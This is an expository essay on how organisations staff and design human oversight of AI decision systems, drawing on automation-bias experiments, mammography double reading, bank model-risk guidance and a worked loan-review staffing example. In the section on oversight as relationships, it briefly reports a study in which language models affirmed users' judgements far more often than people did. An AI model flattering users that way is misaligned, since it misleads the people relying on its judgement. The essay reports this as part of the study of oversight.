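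It is plausible that most organisations cannot hire any one person who would recognise every failure. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial failed to report that their AI system had got worse. But a doctor trained in statistics might have noticed, and so might an ordinary doctor with a screen that counted disagreements. The claim therefore depends more on the available staff and tools than on any limit to what one person can know.

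Part of the worry about relying on one or two monitors is that they might leave. KNIME's *"Human in the Loop" Isn't Governance If Only One Human Understands It* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells data software, uses the engineering term "bus factor". This is the number of people who would have to leave before work stalls because nobody remaining understands it. In KNIME's invented example, an analyst who has spent two decades refining a company's supplier risk scores retires. Six months later, a supplier with a low risk score turns out to be bad, and nobody can explain the score. A backup has to know the same things, so a second analyst would solve that problem better than a lawyer would. If a team has three different specialists, none of them can replace another.

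Managers can also overrule a monitor who is present and right. Debby Day kept finding mistakes at Cigna and, by her account, got a warning for working too slowly. Three employees who report to the same director may be as easy to ignore as one. Researchers don't seem to have measured whether managers overrule teams less often than individuals.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would be slightly too strong, because an organisation can use several kinds of expertise without putting the experts in one team. A lawyer can set limits before the system goes live, a data scientist can study its error rates each month, and a loan officer can read the files. Having all three review the same output makes sense only if they would catch different errors and wouldn't weaken each other's judgement.

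### Three reviewers, alike or different

An invented example shows how much a mix of expertise could add. Suppose a bank's AI system assesses loan applications, and its errors fall equally into three types: credit errors, such as mistaking a one-off payment for regular income; software errors, such as misreading one bank's statements; and legal errors, such as relying on a fact the lender may not consider. A specialist catches 60% of the errors in their own field and 10% of those in each of the other two. A credit officer working alone therefore catches about 27% of all errors, the average of 60%, 10% and 10%.

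Suppose three credit officers check every application separately, and any one of them can stop it. The chance that all three miss a credit error is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6% of credit errors. For each of the other types, the chance that all three miss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so they catch 27.1%. Overall, they catch about 49% of errors.

If a data scientist and a lawyer replace two of the credit officers, one reviewer knows the field of each error and two don't. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 32.4%, so the mixed team catches about 68% of errors. Without the lawyer, the credit officer and the data scientist catch 49%, as many as three credit officers do. The extra credit officers mostly find errors that the first would have found.

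This result depends on the mix of errors. If more than about 61% of the errors were credit errors, three credit officers would catch more than the mixed team. A bank therefore can't tell which team it needs without knowing what kinds of errors its system makes.

The calculation also assumes that the three reviewers work independently and as hard as they would alone. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the share of errors caught.

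| Situation | Three credit officers | Credit officer, data scientist and lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, full effort, any one can stop an output | 49% | 68% |
| Each person's chance of catching an error falls by a quarter | 42% | 53% |
| The screen hides the evidence for 30% of errors from everyone | 34% | 47% |
| On half the applications, two members copy the third | 38% | 47% |
| Two of the three must agree to stop an output | 23% | 12% |

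Less effort, a shared blind spot and copying each reduce the mixed team's lead from 18 percentage points to between 9 and 13. A shared assumption has the same effect as a shared screen. If all three members trust the income figures because the supplier said they were reliable, none of them will check them.

Majority voting does more damage than any of these. When the mixed team decides by majority, it catches 12% of errors, less than half of what one credit officer catches alone, because two colleagues who see nothing wrong outvote the one person who understands the error. Voting hurts a team of three credit officers less, since they tend to notice the same things. An organisation that lets a diverse panel vote may get worse oversight than it had before.

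Letting any member stop an output also means that more correct outputs get stopped. Suppose each reviewer has a false override rate of 2%, meaning that they wrongly change or reject 2% of the system's correct outputs. If their mistakes are independent, a team of three wrongly stops nearly 6%.

### A second person in the cockpit

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, whose simulated flights showed people following a faulty aid, also tested whether a second crew member would help. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events. It was highly reliable, but it failed to flag six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions. The participants knew that their gauges and map were always right.

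In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did telling people they must verify them.

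Participants who had learned beforehand how others over-rely on automation followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those with ordinary training, but they didn't miss fewer silent events. A parallel NASA study with trained pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

The student experiment tested whether adding a second person with the same expertise helps, since both members of each pair had the same training and saw the same screen. This resembles an office where a manager asks a second employee to monitor the AI between other tasks. Different specialists might have done better, but Skitka's results give no reason to expect that a second employee with the same knowledge would help.

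### Why two monitors may see no more than one

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. In the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. When people with a partner expected only the team's performance to count, they checked the automation less often and found 25% fewer of its failures, the same loss as in the table above. Even when the researchers combined the partners' results, the pairs did no better than one person.

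Another group of pairs expected feedback on their individual performance. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and their combined results were better than one person's. So the problem lay in how the work was set up, which an employer can change.

People also seem to work harder when they can't see what their partner has found. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments modelled on reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. In the first experiment, pairs inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. The pairs' 71% was slightly more than two independent solo inspectors would have found between them. Pairs also raised more false alarms,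 averaging 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 per person working alone.

In the second experiment, the researcher planted marks and presented them to the second inspector as the first inspector's work, so that the first inspector would seem very reliable. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second inspection helped even when it was hurried.

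Someone who reviews an AI system's output is nearly always in that second inspector's position, checking work from a source with a good record. Cymek cites an earlier experiment in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not if the first reviewer was less reliable. A better AI system may therefore lead its human reviewers to put in less effort, and adding a third inspector who sees everyone's marks won't necessarily fix that. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches does at least require separate checks.

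All these experiments tested the effect of adding people with the same skills. But Cymek notes that people loaf more when their contributions duplicate their teammates'. A lawyer who knows that nobody else will spot a legal error may therefore try harder than the third of three credit officers. This would favour cross-functional teams, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Two radiologists and a technician

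Breast screening offers evidence from real patients on a much larger scale. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each examination without knowing each other's opinion, and if either saw something suspicious, the woman went for further tests.

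The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, raising the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 examinations. They also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, or between six and seven for every extra cancer found. Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed the patient, because many were small and slow-growing. The study also can't show how carefully the first radiologist would have read without a second reader.

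The radiologists all had the same expertise, but the Dutch programme also involved mammographers, which comes closer to a test of a mixed team. Mammographers take the images and, though they are not official readers, also note whether they would recall the woman. When a mammographer was suspicious and neither radiologist was, a supervising radiologist looked again. This led to 22 further recalls and six more cancers being found. The radiologists could see the mammographer's opinion, so in those six cases they had wrongly disagreed with a less senior colleague.

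Six cancers are too few to prove much, and the supervisor had filtered the mammographers' suspicions before anyone recalled a patient. Still, people from a different occupation noticed something that two specialists had dismissed, and this made a difference only because the programme let the mammographers bypass those specialists.

Other screening data are less encouraging about second readers. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covered 28,636 women and reported 148 cancers with double reading against 137 with single reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers in that programme settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. Coolen and colleagues found a clearer benefit, which they think may be due to differences in programme design as well as their larger numbers. If so, one reason may be the same as in the loan example, where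 a second reviewer's knowledge helps much less if a colleague can talk them out of using it.

### Pooled diagnoses

People can combine their judgements without meeting. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where 2,069 doctors and medical students had independently proposed diagnoses. The researchers gave a person's first choice full weight, the second choice half, the third a third, and so on, then added up the weights for each diagnosis across a group. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

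Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. Even groups of two did 12.5 percentage points better than individuals. Most of this improvement came simply from having more people, since about 70% of the participants worked in internal medicine and the researchers formed the groups at random.

In the same study, individual specialists working in their own field were right on 66.3% of 166 cases, compared with 77.7% for pairs of doctors from outside that field and 85.5% for groups of nine. On this evidence, an organisation that can't get the ideal specialist may do better with several competent people than with one expert. However, these were tidy written cases, and the doctors weren't reviewing an AI system's answers. Once people have all seen the same wrong answer, their mistakes are no longer independent, so combining their judgments doesn't cancel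 the mistakes out.

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found a similar benefit in mammography. Pooling the independent judgements of several radiologists detected more cancers than a single radiologist did, and outperformed even the best one. Majority voting worked here, unlike in the loan example, because every voter knew how to read a mammogram.

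Pooling opinions may work less well when some members are much better judges than others. *System 2 Diagnostic Process for the Next Generation of Physicians* reports that similar accuracy among the doctors is crucial to the benefit of pooling. Members of a cross-functional team differ greatly, by design, in how well they judge any particular error, so the team can't treat their opinions as interchangeable votes.

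In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled the diagnoses of people and AI systems. These mixed collectives were the most accurate, which supports the idea that adding different judges helps more than adding similar ones. But the AI was a member of the group, whereas an oversight team has to judge the AI's output after seeing it.

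### Groups with an AI adviser

Fewer researchers have studied groups that receive an AI system's advice and then decide together. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared groups and individuals who used an AI system to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups made fairer decisions by one measure, whether decisions are equally accurate for different groups of people. They also gave the AI more credit when they decided correctly. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues observe that groups don't always use AI assistance appropriately, and propose a language model that argues against the group's view.

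*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, studied workers who made decisions in teams with the help of an algorithm. Team size varied from day to day. The researchers suggest that teamwork may have contributed to the algorithm's success, but they couldn't directly compare teams with people deciding alone.

Both studies vary how many people decide, but neither compares a mixed team with a team of the same size made up of similar people. A direct test would give the same AI outputs, including wrong ones, to groups of three credit officers and to groups of one credit officer, one data scientist and one lawyer. None of the studies described here ran this test, so the mixed team's 18-point lead in the loan example is still an invented number.

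### Effective challenge in American banks

American banks already subject their models to a form of independent expert criticism, which regulators call "effective challenge". These models are statistical methods for estimating things such as how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011.

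The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about changes, from the model's development through to its use. The experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

Those requirements correspond to understanding, independence and authority in the definition of meaningful human review. The last one addresses the worry that managers can overrule monitors, because it gives the critic influence however many reviewers there are. The definition doesn't mention time. Information can also be a problem, because the guidance accepts that a bank may not receive the code or data behind a model it buys.

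The experts examine the model's design and assumptions, usually before the bank first uses it, and later compare its predictions with what happened. This is a good way to find faults that no loan officer could see in a single file. But it only checks the model, so a bank could do it well without anyone looking at an individual refusal. The guidance also doesn't require a cross-functional team. It notes that building a model often involves several disciplines and that questions from affected business managers can improve it, but says that the quality of a model check depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises it.

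The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following the 2026 revised guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they describe as new and changing quickly, and tell banks to choose suitable controls for themselves. According to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, a July 2026 note from the consultancy CRA, the regulators plan to ask for information about those systems.

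Effective challenge shows that large organisations can give independent critics a formal role. The guidance gives no figures on how many faulty models those critics stop, so it does not show whether the arrangement works.

### Responsibility, delay and cost

The experiments on social loafing support the objection that a team leaves nobody responsible. Cymek also cites interviews in which healthcare workers said that double-checking medicines could weaken individual responsibility, and that people skipped the check under time pressure and deferred to whoever was senior. A bank's lawyer might assume that the data scientist has dealt with any technical problem, while the data scientist assumes that somebody would have asked about one.

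An employer can reduce this risk by giving each member a question that only they answer and telling them how well they did. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* suggests that expecting individual feedback may be enough to restore members' effort. But the employer can give accurate feedback only if it knows which outputs were wrong, and many organisations never find out.

Teams are also slow. People who review a case separately can work at the same time, so the wait is only as long as the slowest reviewer takes, but most services could not function if a team had to meet about every case. If a hospital's software warns that a patient may have sepsis, the staff cannot wait for a lawyer to review the warning. The team can study such warnings later and improve the system for future patients, but that is too late to help the current one.

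In the loan example, suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications and the AI is wrong on 2% of them, which makes 200 errors. One credit officer catches 53 of these, and the mixed team catches 135. The two extra specialists carry out 20,000 more checks to catch 82 more errors, so at three minutes a check, each additional error takes about 12 hours of work to catch. If the bank hired two more credit officers instead, each would take about 22 hours. Twelve hours of a specialist's time may be reasonable to catch a wrongly refused mortgage, but hardly to catch an error on a small overdraft.

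Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a Dutch breast screening examination at €66 in 2014, with less than a tenth going to the radiologists. If half of the radiologists' share pays for the second reading, that reading costs less than about €4,000 per additional cancer found, excluding the cost of recalling women who don't have cancer. Coolen and colleagues also cite Posso and others, who concluded that double reading was not cost-effective because it hadn't found significantly more cancers.

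A harder problem is that the employer usually chooses the team, pays its members and decides whether they get promoted. A credit officer, a data scientist and a lawyer may know different things but share an interest in keeping the system running. In the calculation, this is a blind spot all three share, and hiring a fourth specialist on the same terms won't remove it. Protection against dismissal, like that in the Platform Work Directive, helps people who want to object, but does less for those who have come to share their employer's view.

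### Approval before use

Ben Green would address such problems by taking the main decision away from the organisation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, bills and official guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security.

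Green would allow algorithms in government but wouldn't hand the decisions to them. A public agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or suits the task badly, the agency shouldn't use it, whoever checks the outputs. The agency would also need evidence that its proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

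Under this "institutional oversight", a welfare office defending a doubtful benefits algorithm would have to show that its kind of review team catches the kind of error the algorithm makes, which the studies above suggest few agencies could do today. It couldn't just say that a caseworker or a team of experts signs every decision. A panel with impressive job titles might reassure the public more than a single clerk would, which makes Green's warning about false security more relevant to teams.

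The main practical difficulty with Green's proposal is that agencies that took the evidence requirement seriously would have to run trials before using many systems, or do without them. Green would probably think that was right for decisions about who goes to prison or loses custody of a child, but the requirement might also delay algorithms that are fairer than the officials they assist. Public approval can also become a formality, especially if few people read the documents. The proposal covers government agencies, so it wouldn't apply to private banks or employers without further legislation.

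### Oversight as a set of relationships

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) starts from the same evidence that human oversight is unreliable, but looks for the remedy in how people work together. Banks argues that most research treats expertise as something a professional has and applies to a machine. Drawing on work by the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, Banks holds that people create and maintain expertise through their dealings with others. A radiologist's ability to question an AI system would then depend partly on having colleagues to argue with.

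Banks discusses three sets of relationships: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken the relationships among professionals. A risk score or a fluent paragraph looks certain, so a professional may no longer ask a colleague for a second opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. Someone used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues.

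Besides accepting or rejecting outputs, professionals who are in contact with developers can help collect and correct data, and design and monitor the model. In the loan example, a credit officer who keeps seeing the same kind of bank statement misread could get the developers to fix the fault, which would prevent more errors than catching it each time. Talking to the people affected can provide facts missing from the files, such as the drivers' accounts in the Uber case.

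On this view, hiring one person from each profession isn't enough to create good oversight. If the data scientist and the credit officer never talk, each knows only part of what is going wrong. Banks's essay is an argument and doesn't measure errors, but it identifies a gap in the three-specialist calculation, which treats each person's detection rates as fixed. A credit officer who regularly talks to a data scientist may come to catch more than 10% of software errors.

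This is in some tension with the experiments, in which people did best when they couldn't see each other's answers. Discussion spreads knowledge, but it also spreads mistakes and lets people rely on one another. The two are compatible if people judge separately first and talk afterward. For example, a bank could have its three specialists assess an application separately, let any one of them stop it, and later bring them together to discuss the cases on which they disagreed.

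## How many people does an oversight team need, and who does what?

Few banks could afford to have a credit officer, a data scientist and a lawyer separately assess every loan application. Suppose a bank's software assesses 1,200 applications a day, a careful check takes six minutes, and each employee can spend six hours a day on checks. Three checks per application would take 360 hours a day, which is the work of 60 people. If the three specialists instead decided each application together as a committee, the bank would need 20 such committees.

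Much of that time would be wasted. The list of facts that a lender may not consider is the same for every application, so the lawyer can write it into the reviewers' instructions once. A committee makes more sense for questions that affect many cases. In an example by Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, while the radiologists still make decisions about individual patients.

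### Four jobs

An organisation can divide oversight into four jobs: reviewing individual cases, deciding the difficult ones, monitoring the system's behaviour over time, and holding the power to suspend the system. One person can do more than one, but each requires different knowledge.

| Job | Expertise | Power | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | The subject, and the kinds of case the tool gets wrong | Change the outcome of a case or hold it back | Before the decision takes effect |
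| Escalation decider | Long experience of the subject and the organisation's rules, with legal and technical advice on call | Make the final decision, and settle how reviewers treat similar cases | Within a fixed deadline |
| System monitor | Statistics and the software, with enough knowledge of the subject to recognise an odd pattern | Demand a correction or recommend suspension | Weekly or monthly, and after every software update |
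| Person who can suspend the system | The harm that could come from running it and from stopping it | Stop the system for some or all cases | Whenever the system is running |

A hiring example from Gaube and colleagues shows why these jobs are hard to combine. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's answers. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially when the applicant's first language isn't English, and the errors can lower the applicant's score. A hiring manager looks at one interview at a time, gets a warning if the transcript seems unreliable, and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants. Compliance officers decide whether a reported problem concerns fairness.

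The manager can make sure a bad microphone doesn't count against an applicant, and the technician can notice that non-native speakers score lower overall, but neither could easily do the other's job.

A reviewer with six minutes can read a file but can't wait for an applicant to find a missing payslip. The reviewer escalates such cases to someone with more time and experience, who can ask the lawyer or the data scientist when a case depends on the law or the software. The bank then pays for specialist advice only on the applications that need it.

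Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a research seminar in 2025 and tried it on paper for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and radiology. They filled in a template that describes who monitors what and who can intervene. This exercise can expose gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show how many errors the resulting team would catch.

### The sum for 1,200 applications

If the bank gives the job to two employees, they have 12 hours a day between them, or 36 seconds per application, including the time it takes to open the file.

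For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of marking student work to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again, and all four groups concluded that this couldn't be done. They then discussed checking only some of the answers, such as those given full marks or zero, or those of students about to fail. Some suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

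The two bank employees will probably also end up choosing which applications to read, and their manager won't know how they choose. The bank would do better to make that choice openly.

Suppose the software refuses 180 of the 1,200 applications or marks them as uncertain. The bank could assign people to review all 180 and a random 5% of the other 1,020, which adds 51. At six minutes each, the 231 reviews would take about 23 hours, or just under four people's time.

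| Arrangement | Applications to review each day | Time for each | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two monitoring employees | 1,200 | 36 seconds | 2 |
| Full review | 1,200 | 6 minutes | 20 |
| All refusals and uncertain cases, plus a 5% sample of the rest | 231 | 6 minutes | 4 |

The result depends heavily on each check taking six minutes. If a careful check takes nine, full review needs 30 people and the cheaper design needs six. Staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, point out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. A bank could time a few careful reviewers on real files before deciding how many to hire.

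The four reviewers do only one of the four jobs. If they escalate 12 cases a day and each takes half an hour to decide, that is six hours of work a day, or another full-time post. If staff are away for 15% of working days, the bank needs about six people to fill those five posts. It also needs a part-time data scientist to monitor the system and a manager who can suspend it. The cheaper design therefore needs more than three times as many people as the two the bank might first have had in mind, though far fewer than full review.

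### What the smaller team gives up

Under the cheaper design, nobody looks at 969 of the day's 1,200 applications. Those decisions remain solely automated, and the bank must treat them as such legally and in what it tells customers. The 51 sampled applications get meaningful review only if the bank holds back the decisions until someone has checked them.

The sample also spares very few people from the software's mistakes. If the software wrongly approves 1% of the 1,020 applications, it makes about ten such mistakes a day, and the sample will include one roughly every two days. The sample's main use is to show the system monitor how often the software goes wrong in cases nobody would otherwise read.

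An organisation has to decide which mistakes would do the most harm before it decides which outputs to review in full. A bank might reasonably worry more about wrongly refusing loans than wrongly approving them, even though a wrongly approved loan can leave someone with debts they can't repay. If a hospital uses software to sort patients by urgency, the worst mistake may be to class a very ill patient as not urgent, and a team that reviewed only the urgent cases would miss it.

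The "uncertain" category is also risky because the software usually determines which cases go in it. If the software misreads one bank's statements but rates its readings as certain, the resulting approvals end up among the 1,020.

The EDPS staff warn that reviewers may miss errors affecting particular groups if the sample is badly designed. Suppose 2% of the 1,020 applicants are recent immigrants, whose credit records the software handles poorly. A 5% sample would include about one of them a day. According to the European Union report, an organisation should make its sample representative, check more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and use the findings to improve the system and the training. For instance, the bank could review half of the immigrants' applications, which would take only another hour a day.

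For decisions that are hard to reverse, the bank might want two people to check each case without seeing each other's answers. Doing this for all 180 refusals and uncertain cases would take another 18 hours a day, or three more reviewers.

### What reviewers need to do the job

The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the guidance followed a public consultation and gives organisations examples and questions to work through. It covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists manageable workloads, suitable timing, real authority to override, training and continued monitoring among the guidance's requirements.

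*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, distinguishes the "designers" who set up a review from the "assessors" who carry it out. The distinction is useful because an assessor can't fix a screen that leaves out half the file. The authority stresses that the document is not a checklist and that some of its questions won't apply to every process.

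Much of the draft's advice about people concerns what information an assessor can see and use. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, an unusually large amount looks like fraud until someone spots a misplaced comma. The assessor needs access to facts the system didn't have and permission to act on them. The authority also sees reasons for limits, because assessors have their own prejudices and people may find it distressing when an official contacts them for more information. Assessors therefore need training in when such contact is worthwhile.

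The draft also describes a delivery company that divides the handling of complaints about its couriers between software and a person. The software uses the customer's rating to select complaints for further investigation, and the person judges whether each complaint is specific and serious enough. The company decides only after both steps. This uses the person's time well, but nobody checks the software's selections.

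In a document that does not represent the EDPS's official policy, EDPS staff recommend training reviewers in how the system works, where its limits are and how to take control of a decision. They also recommend practice on examples of the system's failures, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. If a decision has no clear right answer, reviewers need criteria for judging it.

Reviewers also need to know which type of mistake to look for. Wrongly blocking a payment as fraud annoys a bank's customer, whereas missing a breast cancer can kill a patient. A reviewer who has learned only to "check the output" may give both kinds of mistake the same attention.

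The EDPS staff expect a reviewer to want to prevent unfair outcomes and, where the task calls for it, to have subject expertise. They say stable contracts, fair pay and reasonable hours help people do the work properly. They give the example of content moderators at subcontractors, who may have to judge violent or abusive material within seconds and often have no counselling.

Screen design can hurry reviewers or slow them down. According to the European Union report, even the colours on a screen can make a reviewer more likely to accept a decision hastily. A screen can also show too much information to take in, or too little to judge the case. The colours of the red, amber and green dashboard could encourage haste, and a manager who never opens the answers sees too little information.

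The experts who tried the grading task also sketched screens that would have helped them. All four groups in the study by Faas and colleagues wanted to sort or group the answers so that they could start with the most important ones. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only a button for finishing the task, because having to decide on every answer tempted them to regrade everything. Leaving out those buttons may be sensible when an overseer is meant to check only a selection. But if a bank promises to review every refusal, this design would let a refusal that nobody had read go out looking the same as one that a reviewer had approved.

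### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most studies of reviewers last an hour or two, which is too short to show what happens when the work becomes routine. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university statistics tutors for three months. Alongside their normal work, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with weekly exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

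The students and the assistant had 2,493 interactions, too many for the tutors to review as they happened. The tutors therefore did the system monitor's job and couldn't correct an answer before a student read it.

The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, gave them four questionnaires and held workshops after six and 12 weeks. At the first workshop, tutors described the work as tiring, boring and tedious. They also didn't know whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the comments before using them to change the assistant.

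In week nine, the researchers introduced a new version of the screen. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other and send messages to students. They also received feedback on their own comments. At the same time, the researchers used the tutors' earlier comments to change the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would give shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

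Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which one tutor said gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, all but one reported feeling more competent than before the changes, and the other reported no difference. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that it mattered, since the assistant had changed only once. Reviewers who choose interesting cases may also miss serious mistakes in dull conversations. An employer could let them choose some cases and assign the rest at random.

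Tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, sometimes gave contradictory comments, and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that a better screen can display a standard and help people discuss it, but someone in the organisation still has to set the standard and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, the result depends on who reviews the conversation. In the bank, this task would suit the escalation decider, who already rules on difficult cases and could turn those rulings into written guidance for the reviewers.

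The study involved only eight people at one university, who used the new screen for about three weeks. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found, so nobody knows whether happier tutors were better overseers. But anyone who reads a machine's output every week and never hears what happened next could plausibly have the same complaints. An employer can address this fairly cheaply by telling reviewers which of their corrections led to changes.

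### Names, deadlines and deputies

In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The technician and the compliance officers can all stop the system, but that doesn't determine who has to. An organisation can avoid this risk by naming one person for each job on each shift and writing down what they have to act on. For instance, the system monitor might have to report within a day if the refusal rate for any group of applicants rises by a fifth.

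Reviewers also need to know when to escalate. The bank could require it when a document is missing, when they disagree with the software but can't explain why, or when they see the same odd result for the third time that week. Each escalated case needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody meets it. If the software's decision goes out automatically at the deadline, disputed refusals will become final whenever staff are too busy to review them in time. Holding the decision is safer for most loans, but waiting may harm a hospital patient, so a hospital needs a second person who can decide at once.

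The EDPS staff note that people will use these powers only if they don't fear the consequences. They describe Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and used tax records to identify welfare recipients who might owe money. Many employees processed the debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The Dutch draft gives a similar example, in which a company that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the customer's favour too often.

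A bank could protect its reviewers by withholding individual override figures from the director who bought the software, and by judging overrides on whether they were justified. It could also ban targets that give reviewers less than the six minutes it planned for. When a reviewer misses an error, the EDPS staff want organisations to investigate the alerts, procedures and screen design as well as the person. They also mention Johann Laux's proposal to rotate people in supervisory roles, so that those people don't come to share the interests of the organisation they oversee. The drawback of frequent rotation is that each new system monitor would need time to learn what normal results look like.

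Each job on an oversight team needs a deputy who has the same knowledge and powers and does the work often enough to stay good at it. If one of the bank's four reviewers is ill and has no deputy, the other three have 18 hours between them, just enough for the 180 refusals and uncertain cases. They will probably drop the random sample, and few people outside the team will notice. A deputy matters most for the person who can suspend the system, because software can go wrong at night or during a holiday.

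Even a manager who is at work may hesitate to suspend the software, because applications will keep arriving. If people need at least six minutes to decide an application without it, the four reviewers can handle at most 240 a day, and the backlog will grow by at least 960 a day. The manager needs a fallback that limits this disruption. In the radiology example by Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the AI only for the conditions where it is failing and reports the problem to the vendor. They also note that many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system that can land every aircraft safely. A bank could stop the software for one type of loan, or tell customers that decisions will take longer.

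### Sharing and buying in expertise

A small organisation may find case review easier than a large one. If a housing association receives 40 applications a day, one employee can spend six minutes on each and review them all in four hours. But the association probably has no data scientist or lawyer, and nobody to take over when that employee is away.

Legal advice is fairly easy to share, because many organisations have the same questions. In January 2026, the law firm Shoosmiths wrote *Humans in the lead* for London Councils, which represents the capital's local authorities. The report covers officers who help train a model, choose tools or correct a tool's outputs, and residents who report a mistake. It concludes that Article 22 doesn't directly apply to training a model or choosing a tool, but may apply when an officer reviews a decision about a particular person. One report can spare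 dozens of councils from paying for the same research, but it is only a general guide, so a council with an unusual system would still need its own advice.

Organisations that use the same software can also share a system monitor. If ten housing associations each have 40 applications a day, a data scientist who compares results from all ten sees 400 a day, and may notice a pattern within weeks that would take one association months to find. The associations could share totals instead of personal files. They could also train each other's staff as deputies, provided that visiting deputies have the authority to change the host's decisions.

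An organization can also hire outside reviewers. Some hospitals already pay outside companies to read scans at night, but Gaube and colleagues point out that these companies may use different AI systems. An outside radiologist may know the medicine well but not the mistakes that the hospital's software tends to make. The hospital would have to train these radiologists and include their corrections in its own monitoring.

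The cheapest source of technical expertise is often the vendor, which usually knows the software best and may be the only company able to repair it. But a vendor that monitors its own product has a reason to call a fault minor, because it would lose money if the customer stopped using the product. Gaube and colleagues list dependence on vendors as one of the things that limit hospitals' ability to oversee AI.

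A vendor and its customer may also each rely on the other to catch mistakes. The European Union report gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system confidently.

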